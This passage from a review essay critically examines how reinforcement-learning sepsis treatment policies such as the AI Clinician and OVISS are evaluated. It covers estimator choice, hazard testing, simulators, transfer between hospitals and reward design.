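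This happens because of how researchers divide the doses. Most doses in the records are small and a few are very large. If four levels each hold a quarter of the doses, the typical doses for the lower three are close to zero on the scale of the plot. When a policy recommends one of those three, subtracting its recommendation from the dose the patient received barely changes the result, so the plot essentially shows mortality against the dose received. Sicker patients received larger doses and died more often, so the curve rises away from zero whichever of the three levels the policy recommends.

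The original plot has a further weakness, which Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply. It averages the difference over a patient's stay, so someone who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as having followed the recommendation exactly. When they added up the absolute differences instead, the result changed.

Jeter and colleagues found that results also differed between the two databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who got about 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended died nearly twice as often as those who got the recommended amount. In the eICU data, the same shortfall seemed to make no difference. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the MIMIC-III test set was much smaller (3,417 patients against 80,257) and so gave noisier curves, and that doctors don't know whether giving less fluid does harm. Both points are reasonable, but if the MIMIC-III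 curve is mostly noise, the eICU curve is the better evidence, and it gives no reason to prefer the recommended volume to a litre less.

### Rankings that depend on the method

Most studies compare a new algorithm with older ones and with clinicians, using whichever estimator the researchers prefer. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, examined how far the results depend on such choices. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data. They used the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 treatments, but took death in hospital as the outcome. They also left the fluid given in the current window out of the state, because it is part of the action the program chooses.

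The algorithms' performance changed substantially with the estimator and the reward design. Under some combinations, random policies beat reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues also found that the learned policies could do worse than supervised learning, which just predicts what clinicians would do, and that many published studies had omitted such comparisons.

A random policy would give large doses of vasopressor to patients with normal blood pressure, so it is unlikely to treat sepsis well. If it scores highly, the evaluation probably doesn't distinguish good treatment from bad. In that case, a high score for a learned policy is uninformative too, even if the policy is good.

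Part of the inconsistency arises because studies use "direct method" for several different calculations. In Luo and colleagues' formula, the Q-values estimate the outcome if clinicians take over after the recommended treatment, whereas FQE estimates the outcome if the new policy continues to the end. A policy that stops vasopressors early might look harmless by the first calculation, because clinicians restart them, but dangerous by the second.

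The policies are also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 percent of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14 percent. Researchers must rely on the estimates described above to choose among these conflicting policies.

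*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) deals with this choice and asks researchers to report how they made it. The top-scoring policy's score is too high whenever luck affects the scores. Sun and Tang, for example, trained 40 candidates for each kind of policy, using five random seeds and eight settings. If 40 policies were equally good and their estimated survival rates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the top-scoring one would look about 2.2 points better than it was. With 500 candidates, the number the AI Clinician's researchers trained, the error would be about 3 points. The real error is smaller because the policies are scored on the same test patients, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Both groups removed this error by evaluating the chosen policy on patients they hadn't used to select it. Doing so doesn't remove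 errors that affect every set of patients alike, such as hidden confounding.

### What a published dataset has to keep

Researchers usually evaluate a policy on a data release that drops, averages or groups some of the information in the full hospital record. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows when this loss of information makes an evaluation impossible, however many patients the release contains.

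Their condition is that whenever a release gives two different patient histories the same record, the importance sampling ratio π_e / π_b for each treatment must be the same in both. In the invented example of confounding, doctors gave a vasopressor to 80 percent of severely ill patients and 20 percent of mildly ill ones. Evaluating a policy of giving it to everyone requires weighting each treated patient by 1/0.8, or 1.25, if severely ill and by 1/0.2, or 5, if mildly ill. A release that omits severity merges the two groups, so nobody can tell which weight belongs to which patient. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the estimated survival rate could then be uncertain by as much as 60 percentage points, even if the user knows both treatment probabilities.

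The release doesn't have to include everything. If doctors had treated half of each group, every treated patient would have a weight of 2, and the release could omit severity without harming the estimate. Researchers can also compare two policies that treat the merged patients identically, even when they can't determine the value of either.

Binning merges histories in this way, since a patient whose blood pressure fell and recovered on norepinephrine can have the same average pressure as one who never needed the drug. Lee and colleagues propose adding a single label to each record, chosen to separate the histories whose weights differ most. On 24 tasks built from a recommendation dataset, labels with up to 64 categories reduced the median ambiguity by 93 percent. Their theory covers a single decision with known treatment probabilities. Sepsis treatment involves up to 18 decisions with estimated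 probabilities, so the theory gives a minimum requirement for that case.

### What to ask of a claimed gain

Much of this was clear by January 2019, when seven of the critique's authors, again including three who worked on the AI Clinician, published *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Later studies have still reported large gains with little evidence, so readers have to check those claims themselves.

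A study should first report overlap, meaning how often clinicians gave the treatments the policy recommends, separately for mild and severe illness. It should also compare the patients weighted most heavily in the estimate with everyone else in SOFA score and length of stay. The policy may agree with doctors only about patients who need no treatment, and an average over all patients can hide this.

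Papers should report the ESS next to every reweighted estimate. If 15 percent of patients die under usual care, a policy that reduced this to 13 percent would be an excellent result for sepsis. For that difference to be twice the standard error, the estimate needs an effective sample of about 1,300 patients. Gottesman and colleagues had 25, and the one-hour policies that Sun and Tang tested on hourly data had about 50. Samples that small could reveal only an effect so large that the fluid trials would probably have detected a similar one.

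Confidence intervals need the same scrutiny. Researchers usually compute them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the estimate each time. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did this 10,000 times with 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV to compare a program's policy with clinicians' care. That many repetitions make the calculation precise but don't add patients. If an estimate depends on 25 equally weighted patients who all survived, every bootstrap sample shows 100 percent survival and the interval has zero width. Yet if the true death rate were 11 percent, all 25 would survive about one time in 20. Komorowski and colleagues also warn that when WIS is biased, the bootstrap interval around it may be biased too.

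A learned policy claimed to be an improvement should also score higher than simple policies evaluated in the same way: random doses, no treatment, the most common treatment in each state, and a network that imitates clinicians. If never treating anyone scores well, the evaluation is broken, and the learned policy's score should not count as evidence.

Finally, a gain should appear under estimators that fail in different ways. WIS errors come mainly from a shortage of matching patients and FQE errors from extrapolation, so a gain that appears in only one of them may be a product of the method. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* used both on three kinds of policy and found that the estimates varied considerably and the confidence intervals overlapped, which leaves no policy clearly best. Agreement between the estimators is more convincing, but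 it doesn't guard against errors they share, because both use the same records, with the same windows and missing information.

The stroke study shows that a policy's estimated gain can be statistically significant and still be false. Its ESS was 0.21 percent of the patients, which ruled out importance sampling and left FQE as the main estimator. FQE gave the learned policy a small advantage over clinicians, with a 95 percent interval just above zero. Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome increased the advantage by almost half and reduced the p-value from 0.048 to 0.0002. The study attributes the improvement to confounding, although by the usual standards these results would be strong evidence that the policy was better.

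## Testing for dangerous advice and in other hospitals

An estimated gain in survival, even a correct one, is an average over patients, so it can hide deaths caused by dangerous advice. Suppose a policy saves 20 of every 1,000 patients through better ordinary dosing but gives five others a fatal dose. An accurate evaluation would report a net gain of 15 lives per 1,000, although a hospital could have prevented the five deaths by blocking a few recognisable mistakes. A small evaluation, with an effective sample of 50 patients, would have a 78 percent chance of including none of these deaths. Clinicians also rarely give the most dangerous doses, so the records contain little evidence of what happens after them.

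Researchers can check the recommendations directly for such mistakes, without estimating how patients would have fared. A program can do this for every patient in the database.

### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested the AI Clinician with a method from safety engineering, in which developers list the hazards, turn each into a requirement and test the program against it. Three of the researchers had also worked on the original program. The team used the literature and the opinions of expert clinicians to define four hazards, which cover too little and too much of each treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

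| Hazard | Patient | Dose | Data points with such a patient | Clinicians gave that dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor, at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure up to 55, central venous pressure up to 5 | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
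| Too much fluid | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 37% |

Clinicians made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III. The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079, or 6.6 percent fewer. It chose each hazard less often than clinicians did, except too little fluid, where the difference was not statistically significant. The significance tests treat all data points as independent, but each patient contributed many, so the p-values are probably too small. The clinicians' counts for the four hazards add up to exactly 1,000 more than the stated total. Some cases may have met two definitions, or the total may contain a typing error.

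The program could avoid a "hazardous" choice without making a better decision than the clinicians, because it had no information about many of their reasons. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated mostly in patients who were otherwise fairly well, with low SOFA scores and low lactate, and Festor and colleagues think the clinicians may have tolerated it on purpose. Some patients at the end of life probably remained in the data. Doctors may also deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages.

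The researchers then trained a new version with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, a figure they found by trial and error. Hazardous recommendations fell to 18,929, which is 12 percent below the clinicians' total. The new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably because the penalty discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

This effect is modest for what the paper calls safety constraints, because a penalty lowers a choice's score but doesn't forbid it. If survival still counts as +100 and death as −100, a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, so the program will still recommend a hazardous dose if it estimates that the dose improves survival by more than that. Grouping patients weakens the penalty further. If the new version still uses clusters, and a fifth of the untreated patients in one cluster had a pressure below 55, the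 average penalty for not treating that cluster is only 6 points.

Festor and colleagues' value estimates can't show how much the safety penalty reduced the policy's performance. They conclude that the reduction was small, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90. But a value of 99.5 would mean that almost no patients died, and the value of 0 they estimated for clinicians would mean that about half did. Neither death rate is believable for these patients. The counts of hazardous recommendations don't depend on these estimates and are much better evidence.

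A rule outside the learned policy could block all four hazards completely. It would also block the occasional dose that a doctor has good reason to give, so it should only withhold the program's advice and leave the decision to the doctor.

Even a policy that never triggers the four rules can be dangerous. The hypothetical woman with septic shock has a pressure of 58, so advice to stop her norepinephrine would not count as a hazard at the 55 threshold. The man whose pressure fell to 55 and recovered on norepinephrine has an average of 66 over the four-hour window, so a check that uses averages would miss his low reading. Festor and colleagues mention other hazards they did not test, such as giving fluid boluses to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs.

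### Reviewing individual patients

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, read patients' notes alongside the program's predictions to look for mistakes that a list of anticipated hazards would miss. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its public code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions, and searched for two kinds of suspicious case. In one, the policy recommended aggressive treatment that clinicians had given at most 1 percent of the time to patients in that state. In the other, the model predicted a far better outcome than the patient had. For each patient they chose, they simulated the patient's course under the policy five times and compared the results with the real course.

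One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had largely stopped fluids and vasopressors, and an earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid in four hours and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In two of the five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving these doses.

The recommendation was based on six patients, all of whom survived. With the most common treatment for that state, 148 patients survived and 13 died, a survival rate of 92 percent. If the aggressive treatment had the same survival rate, there would be a 60 percent chance that all six patients survived. The AI Clinician excluded treatments with fewer than five examples, so this one barely qualified.

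Ji and colleagues then checked how common the problem was. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely given the recommended treatment, there were on average 6.4 examples of it, compared with 154.5 of the most common treatment. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87, and a large dose in 49. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the transitions in the training data.

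The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care. In all five simulated courses, he received less fluid and vasopressor and was alive after 90 days. Changing those two treatments could not plausibly have kept him alive that long, and the state contained nothing about his cancer.

The review also uncovered an error in the data preparation. The code ends each record after 20 four-hour windows and then adds the patient's 90-day outcome, as if the stay had finished there. The model therefore overestimates the chance that a stay will end in earlier windows, even for a patient in critical condition. In the training data, 4.9 percent of patients who survived to discharge were still on a vasopressor in their last window, compared with 52.8 percent in the simulated courses. The length of the windows may also contribute, because the data show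 the maximum dose for all four hours even if the patient needed the drug only at the start.

Ji and colleagues found the bias towards early endings by simulating the clinicians' own care and comparing the full range of record lengths with those in the training data, where short records were less common. They point out that the bias is less obvious from the average length alone, which Komorowski and colleagues had used to check the model's fit.

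Reviewers can find faults quickly by choosing the strangest cases, but they need a large random sample to estimate how often those faults occur. If they find no dangerous advice for 300 randomly chosen patients, the true rate could still be about 1 percent. Reviewers may also judge the advice differently if they know what happened to the patient.

In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020), three intensive-care consultants saw data from ten patients, similar to the data used to train the programs, and chose doses of vasopressors and fluids, each with a margin of uncertainty. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose fell outside all three consultants' margins at 23.3 percent of the decisions. The dose the patient received fell outside them at 3.3 percent, as did the dose from a newer program that uses the patient's history. For fluids, the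 AI Clinician's dose fell outside all three margins slightly less often than the dose the patient received, at 10.0 percent of decisions compared with 13.3 percent.

The percentages are consistent with 30 decisions, so the vasopressor result would be seven cases against one. Li and colleagues call the study a small pilot. Disagreement with three consultants identifies cases that somebody should examine, but it doesn't prove that a dose is dangerous, since the program is supposed to improve on current practice.

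### Withholding advice

A program can also estimate its uncertainty and withhold advice when the uncertainty is above some limit. Even if a treatment's average effect is known perfectly, nobody can say whether a particular patient will live. More data can't remove this uncertainty, and it is not by itself a reason to withhold advice. A much better reason is that the average effect is uncertain because few similar patients received the treatment. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (2021) is about separating these kinds of uncertainty.

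All six bypass-like patients survived with the aggressive treatment, but the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for their survival rate is only 61 percent. For the common treatment, with 148 survivors out of 161, the lower end is about 87 percent. A program that compares the lower ends would choose the common treatment, and one that requires 20 examples would exclude the aggressive treatment.

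Such rules catch rare treatments, unusual patients and some data errors, such as a weight entered in pounds that makes a patient look unlike anyone in the records. A program can apply them when it gives advice or during training. According to Wang and colleagues, a guarded form of conservative Q-learning penalises inflated values for patients and treatments with too little support in the data. It is related to the method in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025).

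The rules miss mistakes where data is plentiful, such as those caused by confounding by severity. More records only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives the example of fluid lost through the skin and breath, which hospitals can't record electronically. Without this information, a program may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly swollen with it.

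Withholding advice also has a drawback. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the greatest uncertainty when patients began to deteriorate, so a strict rule may withhold advice just when a doctor wants help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are in shock, and the program withholds advice for 60 of them and for 40 of the other 900. The overall rate is only 10 percent, but most patients in shock get no recommendation. Studies should therefore report the rate separately by severity. When estimating the policy's value, they should also assume ordinary care wherever the program gives no advice, because that is what patients would receive.

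### ICU-Sepsis

A simulator lets researchers try a policy on artificial patients and see the outcome immediately. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides one built from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. It largely follows the AI Clinician's design, with 716 states, four-hour steps and 25 treatments, and estimates transition probabilities by counting transitions in the records. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, without discounting, so a policy's average reward is the share of simulated patients who survive.

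The simulator allows a treatment in a state only if clinicians gave it in that state at least 20 times. If a policy picks any other treatment, the simulator substitutes an allowed one at random. Choudhary and colleagues also built a version with the AI Clinician's threshold of five. In the real data, 77 percent of patients survived.

| Policy | Survival with a threshold of 20 | Survival with a threshold of 5 |
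|---|---|---|
| Random treatments | 78% | 74% |
| Clinicians' estimated habits | 78% | 77% |
| Best possible in the simulator | 88% | 96% |

Allowing rarer treatments in the simulator is enough to raise the best policy's survival rate by eight percentage points. Choudhary and colleagues suspect that the policy exploits treatments that happened to go well for a few patients in the hospital records. The simulator reproduces such sampling errors as if they were real treatment effects, so a policy that exploits them gets a high score, and testing it on a million simulated patients would not reveal the problem.

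Random treatment does as well as clinicians at the higher threshold, so the simulator is a poor test for dangerous advice. If a policy stops norepinephrine in a patient in shock, which clinicians almost never did, the simulator substitutes a treatment that clinicians did give, and the simulated patient doesn't die of the policy's choice. This substitution makes sense for comparing algorithms, because nobody knows what the dangerous choice would have done, but it hides the mistakes that a safety test should find.

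Choudhary and colleagues also compared five algorithms that learn by trial and error. Two reached 86 percent survival, close to the best possible, while the weakest reached 79 percent. They needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to settle on a policy. The result is useful to algorithm designers, but a program that learns from hospital records can't practise on patients. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use the simulator to guide medical practice.

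A simulator with a fixed list of states also allows *formal verification*, in which a program proves that a policy meets a requirement in the model. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies this to sepsis. The proof covers every patient course the model allows, which no sample of patients can do, but it may not hold for real patients if the model is wrong. If the model wrongly predicts that patients on high vasopressor doses go home within four hours, the proof relies on that error.

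### MedGym

MedGym, the 2026 benchmark with a separate continuous-time simulator for each patient, avoids several of these limits and allows policies to choose exact doses. Each simulator combines simple equations for the body with a neural network that corrects them. Its state has six variables: oxygen saturation, oxygen pressure in the blood, bilirubin, level of consciousness, urine output and lactate. The treatments are oxygen, a vasopressor and fluid.

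The sepsis version leaves out blood pressure, although raising it is the main reason to give a vasopressor. In the equations, the drug raises lactate, lowers urine output and directly improves nothing. The reward also penalizes its use twice, through the SOFA score and through a separate penalty. In the same equations, fluid improves oxygen levels, lowers lactate and raises urine output, with no harm to the lungs. The neural network may correct some of this for individual patients, but a policy that withheld vasopressors from the woman with a blood pressure of 58 could well score highly.

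The main finding was that more personalised policies led to lower SOFA scores. With fixed decision times, the average score over the course of treatment was 6.41 for policies trained on a patient's own simulator, 7.23 for policies trained on groups of similar patients, and 7.96 for one policy for everybody. Wang and colleagues treat the individual result as an upper limit on performance, because each simulator was fitted to the patient's entire record. The later part of that record isn't available during treatment.

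They also trained policies on fixed datasets, as sepsis researchers must, and tested them on ten patients. The individual policies that produced the data ended with an average SOFA score of 5.16. The best policy learned from the data ended at 5.82, and a deep Q-network for all patients ended at 9.34. The original policies were hard to beat because they had learned by trial and error on the same simulators. None of the offline policies in this comparison matched the treatment it had learned from. This difference could be measured directly in the simulator, but with hospital records an inflated estimate might have hidden it.

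A second version of MedGym covers low blood pressure and does include pressure in the state. Pressure was at least 65 mm Hg for 96 percent of the time when individual policies could choose their decision times, and for 78 percent when the times were fixed. With a single shared policy, it was at least 65 mm Hg for about 53 percent of the time in both cases. The patients come from *The Health Gym* by Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues (2022), who trained a neural network to generate artificial records resembling those of 3,910 patients in MIMIC-III. The artificial records reproduce the distributions, correlations and trends of the real ones but contain no new evidence about how patients respond to treatment, so this second test is not independent of the Boston data.

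Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can match every patient's recorded course and still be wrong about the effects of treatments the patients didn't receive. Testing the simulator on another hospital's records doesn't solve this, because those records also contain only the treatments given. Failure in a simulator can therefore be more informative than success. An algorithm that can't find a good policy where the rules are known and data are unlimited is unlikely to do better with real records, but one that succeeds may have learned only how to treat the simulator's patients.

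### Moving to another hospital

A policy that passes these tests on Boston records may still fail at another hospital because the patients, the treatment habits or the recording habits differ. Each difference needs its own remedy, so researchers need to know which has changed.

Patients at different hospitals can differ in age, other illnesses and how sick they are when treatment starts. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) compared intensive-care patients in Utrecht with Boston patients in MIMIC-III to see whether hospitals on two continents could share an early-warning score for sepsis. Septic shock affected 31.3 percent of the Utrecht group and 23.3 percent of the Boston group, and the time before it began also differed. The study did not examine dosing, but a dosing policy would face the same differences between patients.

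A policy's overall survival rate can differ between hospitals even if it works equally well in both for patients who are equally ill. Suppose 95 percent of mildly ill and 65 percent of severely ill patients survive under a policy. Overall survival is 89 percent where a fifth of patients are severely ill, and 83 percent where two-fifths are. Comparing survival within each group shows that the policy works as well in the second hospital as in the first. It is a more serious problem if many of the new patients resemble nobody in the training data. The rules for withholding advice should detect these patients.

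Doctors at different hospitals may give similar patients different doses. Researchers can check for this by applying a model of the old hospital's treatment habits to patients at the new one. If the model predicts norepinephrine for 60 percent of some group and doctors there give it to 30 percent, the researchers need to estimate the habits again before evaluating the policy. The policy's safety also depends on care it doesn't control. A small first volume of fluid may be safe where nurses recheck patients every 20 minutes but dangerous where they return after three hours. Changes in practice can cause the same problems within one hospital, and the Boston records used to train most policies are now more than a decade old.

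Identical care can look different in the data when hospitals record it differently. The woman received 2.1 litres of fluid in the emergency department. If the new hospital's intensive-care system doesn't import that entry, her record will show no fluid, and the program may recommend the same volume again. In a summary of the data, this hospital would seem to give less fluid. Researchers can check whether it gives less or only records less by reading some of the original charts. Other signs of a recording difference are sudden gaps in one measurement, doses that always change on the hour, and values that differ by a constant factor because of their units.

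Moving from intensive care to the emergency department is likely to change all three at once. Patients are at an earlier stage of illness, doctors are still giving the first litres of fluid, and staff may chart a bag of fluid only when they hang it. Few patients have the line needed to measure central venous pressure, so the two of Festor and colleagues' four hazard checks that depend on it would often be impossible. A policy trained on intensive-care records is also based on little data about what happens to patients who never needed intensive care.

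Any of the three changes, or chance, could explain why the AI Clinician's fluid results differed between MIMIC-III and the eICU data. Retraining on local data may help if the patients or treatment changed, but if fluid entries are missing, retraining teaches the program the wrong doses.

### Checks before prospective use

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls for prospective studies focused on safety. Before such a study begins, a policy should pass the following checks on the hospital's own past records. The checks for data problems come first because these problems can invalidate every later result.

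1. Compare a sample of original charts with the program's input, including times, units and any fluid given before intensive care. Correct systematic errors before going on.
2. Compare patients and treatment habits with those in the training data, separately for mild and severe illness.
3. Run the hazard rules on every patient, using individual readings as well as averages. Add locally important hazards, such as fluid for patients with heart failure, and confirm that the blocking rules stop every listed case.
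4. Alter the inputs, for example with the lactate audits described earlier, and look for doses that move in the wrong direction. Check for abrupt changes between consecutive vasopressor doses as well, since these can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.
5. Count how many similar patients support each recommendation, and how often the program withholds advice from the sickest patients.
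6. Ask clinicians to review both random and suspicious cases without knowing which dose came from the program or how the patient fared.
7. Estimate the policy's value against simple alternatives, and report the effective sample size. A high value should not excuse a failure in any earlier check.
8. Fix the program and all its limits, then repeat the checks on the most recent months of records, which nobody has used for training or adjustment. If the program changes afterwards, start again.

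## Evidence at the bedside and the conditions for use

A policy can pass every check on old records and still not help patients, because doctors may ignore its advice or follow it when they shouldn't. Only a prospective study can show whether this happens, and there have been very few. Of the 50 studies of learned treatment policies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on past records alone and two used simulated patients. Three went on to a trial in people, and none of those was about sepsis. The trials tested deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery, and insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes.

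### A trial of insulin dosing

The insulin trial is the closest to sepsis treatment, because the program recommended drug doses to hospital doctors. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One network learned to predict a patient's blood glucose at seven points in the day. A second learned to choose insulin doses, partly by imitating doctors and partly by practising on the first network's predictions. Those predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on patients held back for testing, a large error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0.

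The researchers first compared the program with 15 doctors on 226 insulin doses, using an expert panel's choices as the standard. The program's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. On cases from another hospital, the panel preferred the program's plan to the treating doctor's about 65 percent of the time. Specialists then judged its advice at the bedside for 20 current patients.

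Wang and colleagues ran a five-day trial only after this. It had 16 patients, whose doctors adopted 90.2 percent of the recommendations. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L on the first day to 8.6 on the last. Time in the target range rose from 61.4 to 85.5 percent, and time below it stayed close to 1 percent. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

The trial had no comparison group. The patients were admitted to control their glucose, and they received hospital meals and regular dose adjustments, so their glucose would probably have fallen under any competent doctor. Sixteen patients are also too few to establish safety. Even if severe low blood sugar affected 17 percent of such patients, a group of 16 would have no cases about one time in 20.

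The results provide little evidence about sepsis, because the training data excluded patients with acute illness. Insulin is also easier to test. Its effect shows up in a glucose reading within hours, and doctors can correct an overdose with sugar if they catch it in time. A death from sepsis may come days after the decision that contributed to it. Sepsis researchers could still use the same staged approach, exposing patients to more risk only after the previous stage has gone well.

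### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study of a learned sepsis policy is OVISS, the source of the vasopressin model cited in the 2026 guideline. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine, a narrower question than the AI Clinician's researchers had asked. Every hour, for up to 120 hours after shock begins, the program either starts vasopressin or waits. It doesn't set the dose or determine when to stop the drug.

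The researchers trained the program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a group of 18 hospitals in Pennsylvania. The external testing was much broader than most sepsis policies have had, but all the tests used past records.

In the external data, the program would have given vasopressin to far more patients than clinicians did, and when they were less ill.

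| At the start of vasopressin | Clinicians | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who get it | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimated the program's average reward at 31 points above the clinicians', with a 95 percent interval of 15 to 52. It is hard to say what 31 points means for patients. The estimated gains for the reward's five parts ranged from 25 to 35, which would add up to far more than 31 if all were on the same scale. Among the 628 Californian test patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

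Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared hours in which the clinicians' decision matched the program's with hours in which it didn't, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If matching caused that difference and the ratio applied to the whole stay, the death rate in the external hospitals would fall from 41 percent to about 36 percent.

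That would be a large effect for a drug that has done less well in randomised trials. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and related drugs. The OVISS result corresponds to roughly 0.88, at the favourable end of that range. The trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, and the benefit might depend on giving it at the right time. A subgroup result from VASST, a trial with 778 patients, is weak evidence for this. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review, reports that the trial found no survival benefit overall, but among patients on lower norepinephrine doses, 35.8 percent of those given vasopressin had died by 90 days, compared with 46.1 percent of those on norepinephrine alone. The test for a difference between the subgroups was not statistically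 significant.

Several of the study's own results point to confounding. Matching the program was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49), although the earlier trials had found little improvement in kidney function. Patients whose treatment matched the program may have been less ill in ways the records don't show. The researchers also tested whether matching the program was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which it should not be. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). They count this as a pass because the interval includes 1, but on a logarithmic scale the association is about three-quarters as large as the one reported for survival.

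Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of matching the program and the risk of death by 46 percent. Murray and colleagues point out that the data did not include the timing and choice of antibiotics, control of the infection's source or the use of other vasopressors. Any of these could plausibly have an effect that large. Kalimouttou and colleagues themselves suggest that early vasopressin may reflect more watchful care.

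Some of the patients may not have had septic shock. Murray and colleagues doubt that researchers can reliably identify it in MIMIC-IV and eICU using the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a lactate above 2 mmol/L. The median lactate when shock began was 1.8 mmol/L in both databases, so at least half of those patients were below the threshold at that point.

### The dispute over the reward

The most detailed criticism of the reward comes from The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal on a website that reviews critical care research. Its author, Hrishee Vaidya, also worked on the simulated diabetes trial with Frost. The appraisal lists the points that the program tried to maximise:

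| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour alive | +1 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mm Hg within four hours | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The Bottom Line objects that the weights seem arbitrary. If we count only the points for survival and the penalty for death, and ignore the discount, a patient who leaves for an ordinary ward after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as a patient who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20). Murray and colleagues add that small hourly rewards can accumulate until they outweigh the penalty for death.

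The appraisal also criticises the rewards for changes over the next several hours. Reinforcement learning already takes the future into account, so these rewards can count the same improvement more than once. Suppose vasopressin allows a nurse to lower norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.09 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and nothing else about the patient changes. The SOFA score falls by a point because the dose has crossed the 0.1 threshold and the original score gives no points for vasopressin. If the program compares scores six hours apart at every hourly step, it gives 3 points for this one fall in each of six hours, and another point for the lower norepinephrine dose in each of four hours. Replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin therefore earns 22 points in total, which is more than the penalty for a death.

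In the vasopressin trials, the drug lowered norepinephrine doses but did not reduce deaths overall. A program trained on this reward, which favors lower doses, could therefore recommend vasopressin for most patients even if the drug saved no lives. The association with mortality would then need another explanation, such as confounding.

The result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every part of the reward the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps. Murray and colleagues argue that equal weights made death matter even less, and ask for the opposite test, in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death. That test would be more informative, because a policy that performs well only when lowering norepinephrine is rewarded is hard to defend.

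Murray and colleagues' objection to the discount factor is less convincing. The study used 0.99 per hour and tried values down to 0.90. They say that all of these heavily emphasise long-term outcomes, and suggest trying 0.5 to 0.7. But with hourly steps, a factor of 0.90 reduces a reward one day away to 8 percent of its value, and a factor of 0.7 reduces a reward six hours away to 12 percent. A program trained with a factor of 0.7 or lower would give almost no weight to most deaths. At 0.95, the odds ratio for death was 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. This weaker result may mean that the benefit was never robust, or only that a death two days away counted for 9 percent of the full penalty, compared with 62 percent at 0.99.

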